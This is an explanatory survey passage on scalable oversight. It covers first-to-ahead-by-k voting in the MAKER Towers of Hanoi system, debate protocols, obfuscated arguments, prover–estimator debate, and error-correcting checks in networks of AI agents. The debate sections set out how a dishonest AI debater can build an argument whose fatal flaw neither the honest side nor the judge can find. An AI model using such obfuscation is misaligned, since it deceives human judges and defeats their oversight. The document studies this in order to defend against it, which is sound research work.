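The specification told the agents what the combined program should achieve and, according to Srinivasan and colleagues, made their decisions more cautious. To test whether any mention of safety would have had the same effect, the researchers also gave some single agents extra safety instructions and included those results in the range that the teams had to reach.

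Combining a safety lead with a specification was the most reliable remedy overall in tests that also included a news recommender and ten tasks in writing consulting proposals. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on one task and the smallest on another, so a developer cannot predict how safely a team will behave on a new task from tests of a single agent or from a team's results on a different task.

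## What happens when steps are made very small

Dividing a task into the smallest possible steps can make errors easy to correct or almost impossible to find. In 2025, a system that gave every move of a puzzle to a separate model call made more than a million moves without a mistake. But in 2020, people debating physics problems found that a long argument made of small steps could contain an error that neither side could find.

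### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In tests from 2025, language models that wrote out the whole solution themselves failed beyond five or six disks.

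In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) instead used separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for each move. Each call received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position. The unit was a single move, and the view left out all moves before the previous one.

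Their system, MAKER, protected each move in two ways:

- It discarded answers that had the wrong format or reached a limit of 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.
- It kept asking for answers until one had k more votes than any other, a rule known as first-to-ahead-by-k voting. If k is 3, the votes "right, wrong, right, right, right" settle a move, because the right answer then leads by four votes to one.

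With k = 3, MAKER solved the whole puzzle correctly.

### How voting reduces errors

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers are identical, so their votes add up.

Take any series of votes that the right answer wins. It contains some number n of wrong votes and n + k right ones, so its probability is p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a series that the wrong answer wins, with probability p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k). The first series is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever n is. Every winning series has a losing counterpart like this, so the same ratio gives the odds that the vote ends correctly:

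P(one step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

A task with s steps succeeds only if all of them are correct:

P(all steps correct) = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

For a million steps and p = 0.99, the results are:

| k | Chance that a given step ends up wrong | Chance that all steps are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
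| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising k by one makes an error about 99 times less likely but requires only about one more answer per step. The necessary k therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With k = 4, a step takes an average of 4.1 answers. GPT-4.1-mini was more accurate than this example assumes. With an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle when k is 3.

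### What larger units would cost

Suppose that each call covers m steps instead of one, and that votes count together only if all m steps match. The formula becomes:

P(all steps correct) = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s/m)

An answer is now right with probability p^m. Meyerson and colleagues assume its main rival is an answer with one particular step wrong, which has probability (1 − p) × p^(m−1). The right answer is still p / (1 − p) times as likely as its rival, so each vote is as reliable as before, and the task needs fewer votes. In this model, larger units therefore do not lower the chance of success.

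They do raise the cost, because fewer answers match either candidate. The two probabilities add up to p^(m−1), and all other answers are wasted. Each call is m times as long, but there are only 1/m as many subtasks, so these two effects cancel out. What remains is a cost that grows in proportion to p^(−(m−1)). For p = 0.99 and a fixed k:

| Steps per call (m) | Share of answers that count | Cost compared with single steps |
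|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 times |

With fewer subtasks, k could fall from 4 to 3 without reducing the chance of success, but that would save only a quarter of the cost.

The steep rise comes from comparing whole answers. A program that compared long answers step by step could still use their correct parts, so the table's results apply to this voting rule, not to long units in general.

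The formula also assumes that an answer's cost is proportional to its number of steps, but in MAKER the model has to read the rules and the strategy again on every call. If that reading cost as much as ten steps, the cheapest size for p = 0.99 would be about 27 steps per call, at roughly a sixth of the cost of using one step per call. This calculation assumes that models are as accurate in long answers as in short ones. Meyerson and colleagues expect lower accuracy in long answers because the text of earlier steps can cause errors.

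### What the result depends on

MAKER needed a short summary of the work so far. The positions of the 20 disks and the previous move are compact, and together they contain everything a call needs to follow the strategy. Many tasks have no such summary. In the earlier support team example, a call that received only "90 tickets left, 6 tickets a day" would be missing the fact that the team worked five days a week. All the voters would be missing it, so they could agree on the wrong date.

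The calls also had to avoid making mistakes on the same moves. In two separate runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would explain, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced these shared errors.

If a particular wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting makes an error more likely. Suppose the right answer to one step has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong answer has 0.6. Voting picks the right answer 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% of the time with k = 10. One such step could make a million-step task fail, even if the average accuracy were excellent.

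Finally, the prompt supplied the strategy. A common strategy for an even number of disks alternates two rules:

1. Move the smallest disk one peg to the right, or from the third peg back to the first.
2. Make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

With 20 disks, this takes the stack to the third peg, but with 21 it takes the stack to the middle peg. If someone gave MAKER these rules for 21 disks, every call could follow them correctly and every vote could be unanimous, but the stack would end up on the wrong peg. Checking the final position would reveal the mistake, but voting on moves would not, because all the voters would be following the same wrong strategy.

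Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which includes finding a strategy, from execution. Their main experiment tested only execution. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they also had models propose ways to split the problem and vote on the proposals, and they describe the results as promising.

### A false conclusion from small steps

Debate is another oversight method that relies on small units. In the version Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers. One breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other chooses a claim to dispute. They repeat this process on the disputed claim until they reach one that a human judge can settle.

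*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. A dispute about a large change to a program might narrow to one function, then to a library it uses, and finally to which version of that library is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program. But this works only if one debater can find the claim that matters.

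Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described a way to prevent that. They had tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that the honest debater had no practical way to find. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

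Their recipe is to support the false conclusion with relevant claims that are each about 50% likely to be true. A version in formal logic shows why this works. Let F be the false conclusion and A any statement whose truth neither debater knows. The dishonest debater makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together they imply F, so one of them must be false. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The honest debater knows that exactly one claim is false but can only guess which.

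The dishonest debater can then split both claims again. To defend A, for example, the debater picks another unknown statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A' is true, then A is true". If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. Splitting the other claim the same way leaves four claims, exactly one of them false. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 claims, one of them false, and each looks almost certain to be right.

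Barnes and Christiano also give an example from arithmetic. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater could still argue that it has none, by claiming that there are no factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but identifying the false one would help to factor the number. Splitting the ranges further would eventually produce claims about single divisions. A computer can check each division instantly, but there would be around 10^308 of them.

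Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that a flaw in the list of divisions is far harder to find than a flaw in the proof that the fast test works. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because honest ones could also be long and depend on many claims. Two honest arguments had each reached about 30 claims with less than half written out. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which they thought was probably too much to expect of a judge.

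### Why spot checks fail

Suppose an argument has N steps, exactly one is flawed, and the flaw is equally likely to be in any of them. A judge who examines n steps at random finds the flaw with probability n/N. If there are a million steps, a judge who checks 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw, and would need to check 500,000 to have an even chance.

Successful checks also provide almost no evidence that the argument is sound. Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the argument has no flaws and a 50% chance that it has one. After 1,000 randomly chosen steps turn out to be correct, the chance of a flaw has fallen only to 49.97%, because a flawed argument would nearly always pass the same checks as a sound one.

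Random checks are much more useful when an argument is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. If 10% of the steps were flawed, 44 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can rely on random checks only if an argument is small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

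The Towers of Hanoi solution was neither small nor robust, since a single uncorrected mistake could have ruined it. MAKER succeeded because it checked every move and its calls could nearly always identify the right one. But when neither debater knows whether A is true, p is 0.5, so voting does no better than chance, whatever k is. When there are 10^308 claims, nobody can check them all, even if each one is easy to check.

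Larger units would help if someone could judge them. A checker who could tell which half of a million-step argument contained the flaw could find it in 20 rounds of halving, much as Dai and colleagues searched for the first incorrect line of a program. But in the arithmetic example, there are too many small claims to check, and combining them into larger ones doesn't help because deciding whether any factor lies below X is itself the difficult problem.

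Meyerson and colleagues also decided in advance how to divide the work into moves. In a debate, the person or system that wants to hide an error may choose the steps, and can choose ones that nobody can judge.

### Paying for mistakes in probabilities

Prover–estimator debate changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. The prover argues for an answer. The estimator only states how likely each claim is to be true. Each round works roughly as follows:

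1. The prover divides the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be wrong together.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim and predicts whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The prover divides that subclaim in the next round. The estimator's new probabilities imply a probability for the subclaim, and the prover gains if the difference from the old one is in the predicted direction and loses if it is in the other.

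In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities. The prover also receives a reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate.

Suppose a false claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and add that exactly one is false. If the prover picks a subclaim and predicts that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The prover gains on average only if it knows more than the estimator about where the flaw is, so hiding the flaw from both of them doesn't help it.

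Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average gains from such bets close to zero. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not enormously more if each claim has few subclaims. The proved bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The theorem is therefore more useful when a claim is split into a few parts at a time than when it is split into many small ones at once.

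The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one. It constructs the estimator from the true answers, which would take far too much computation to obtain in practice.

### Fragile arguments

An honest prover also has to be able to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable. A division into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε when each answer has probability at most ε of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

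One example is a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds did, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If a random quarter of them is always wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4 whether there are 60 studies or 60,000.

A chain in which every step is necessary is much more fragile. If exactly one of the N steps, chosen at random, is wrong, each step has only a 1/N probability of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ = N.

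Repeatedly halving the chain does not avoid the problem. Each split has a ρ of 2, and according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. A million-step chain takes 20 rounds, and 2^20 is about a million, so debate saves no work compared with checking every step. It saves work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims in each split, which can happen when a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence.

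If developers set the rewards for robust arguments, a prover with a correct but fragile argument can lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error, because their protocol cannot distinguish correct fragile arguments from incorrect ones. They suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use prover–estimator debate for claims based on uncertain evidence.

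An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, and the July 2026 version corrects this by using the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much the result settles. Barnes and Christiano had asked how to tell an honest long argument from a dishonest one that looks the same. A rule that rejects both is safe but does not distinguish them, and some of the original physics arguments may be too fragile for the new protocol. However, the theorem limits what a dishonest prover can gain even when the argument is fragile, so obfuscation makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. An honest prover may also find a more robust argument for the same conclusion, for instance by using several independent lines of evidence.

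In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate would need to train a highly capable AI system safely.

### A first test with trained models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters to play the two roles. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and a stronger model judged the final claims.

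Training had little effect. The accuracy of the smallest estimator stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. In one debate after training, the first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although its input included the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from them through ordinary training. But the smallest prover hardly changed in training, so it never learned to exploit the estimator's mistakes or to avoid making its own. Its subclaims were also often poor units to judge because they did not bear on the claim above them. The results show that small models had trouble with the task, but they are weak evidence about what larger models would learn.

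The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou did not construct arguments with hidden flaws. They recommend first training models to split claims sensibly and estimate probabilities well, and only then testing them on deep arguments designed to hide an error.

### Errors that local checks cannot clear

Even reliable checks can leave a group of steps unresolved. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) studies this using the theory of error-correcting codes, which recover messages after some symbols have been lost. In the paper's model, some agents judge single steps and others judge whether a group of steps is correct as a whole. Any agent may fail to give a verdict, but a verdict is never wrong.

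Their main example is a proof that the sum of two even numbers, n and m, is even:

1. n = 2k for some integer k.
2. m = 2j for some integer j.
3. So n + m = 2k + 2j = 2(k + j + 1).
4. This is twice an integer, so n + m is even.

Step 3 is wrong, because 2k + 2j equals 2(k + j). Suppose the agents that judge single steps approve steps 1 and 2 but give no verdict on steps 3 and 4. Three other agents check groups of steps:

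| Steps checked together | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Pass | Step 4 is correct |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Fail | Step 3 is wrong, because steps 1 and 2 are correct |
| 2, 3 and 4 | No verdict | Nothing |

The agents find the error even though nobody judged step 3 directly. A pass clears every step in the group at once, but a failure identifies the wrong step only if all the others are known to be correct.

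Now suppose the agent judging step 2 gives no verdict either. The failed check shows that step 2 or step 3 is wrong, but not which. Repeating the check of steps 2, 3 and 4 would not help, because that group also contains both steps. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik call steps 2 and 3 a certificate-stopping set, a group of unresolved steps in which no available check can resolve any of them. They prove that when the agents have exchanged all their results, the steps still unresolved are exactly the largest such set.

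The remedy is to add a check that covers one of the suspect steps but not the other. A check of steps 1 and 2 together would pass, which would show that step 2 is correct and step 3 is the error. More generally, if the added checks can settle at least one step in every stuck set up to a given size, none of those sets remains stuck. The placement of checks can therefore matter more than their number.

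Choosing extra checks at random can also work. If each check has a reasonable chance of settling a step in any given stuck set, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible stuck sets. But if each check covers a few steps of a very large task, most will miss any particular small stuck set, so many more are needed.

An obfuscated argument is like a very large stuck set. The argument as a whole fails a check because both sides know its conclusion is false, but almost any step could still contain the error. More checks would help only if they could determine whether some of the steps are correct, and the dishonest debater has chosen steps that are too difficult or too numerous for that.

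Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik mention MAKER as an example of agents checking each other's work. Their theory fits MAKER only in part, because it covers missing verdicts but not mistaken or shared ones, and MAKER's votes can be wrong. Overlapping checks would also differ from MAKER's repeated votes on one move. For example, a check that compared the positions before and after a block of moves could reveal a wrong move that all the voters had accepted.
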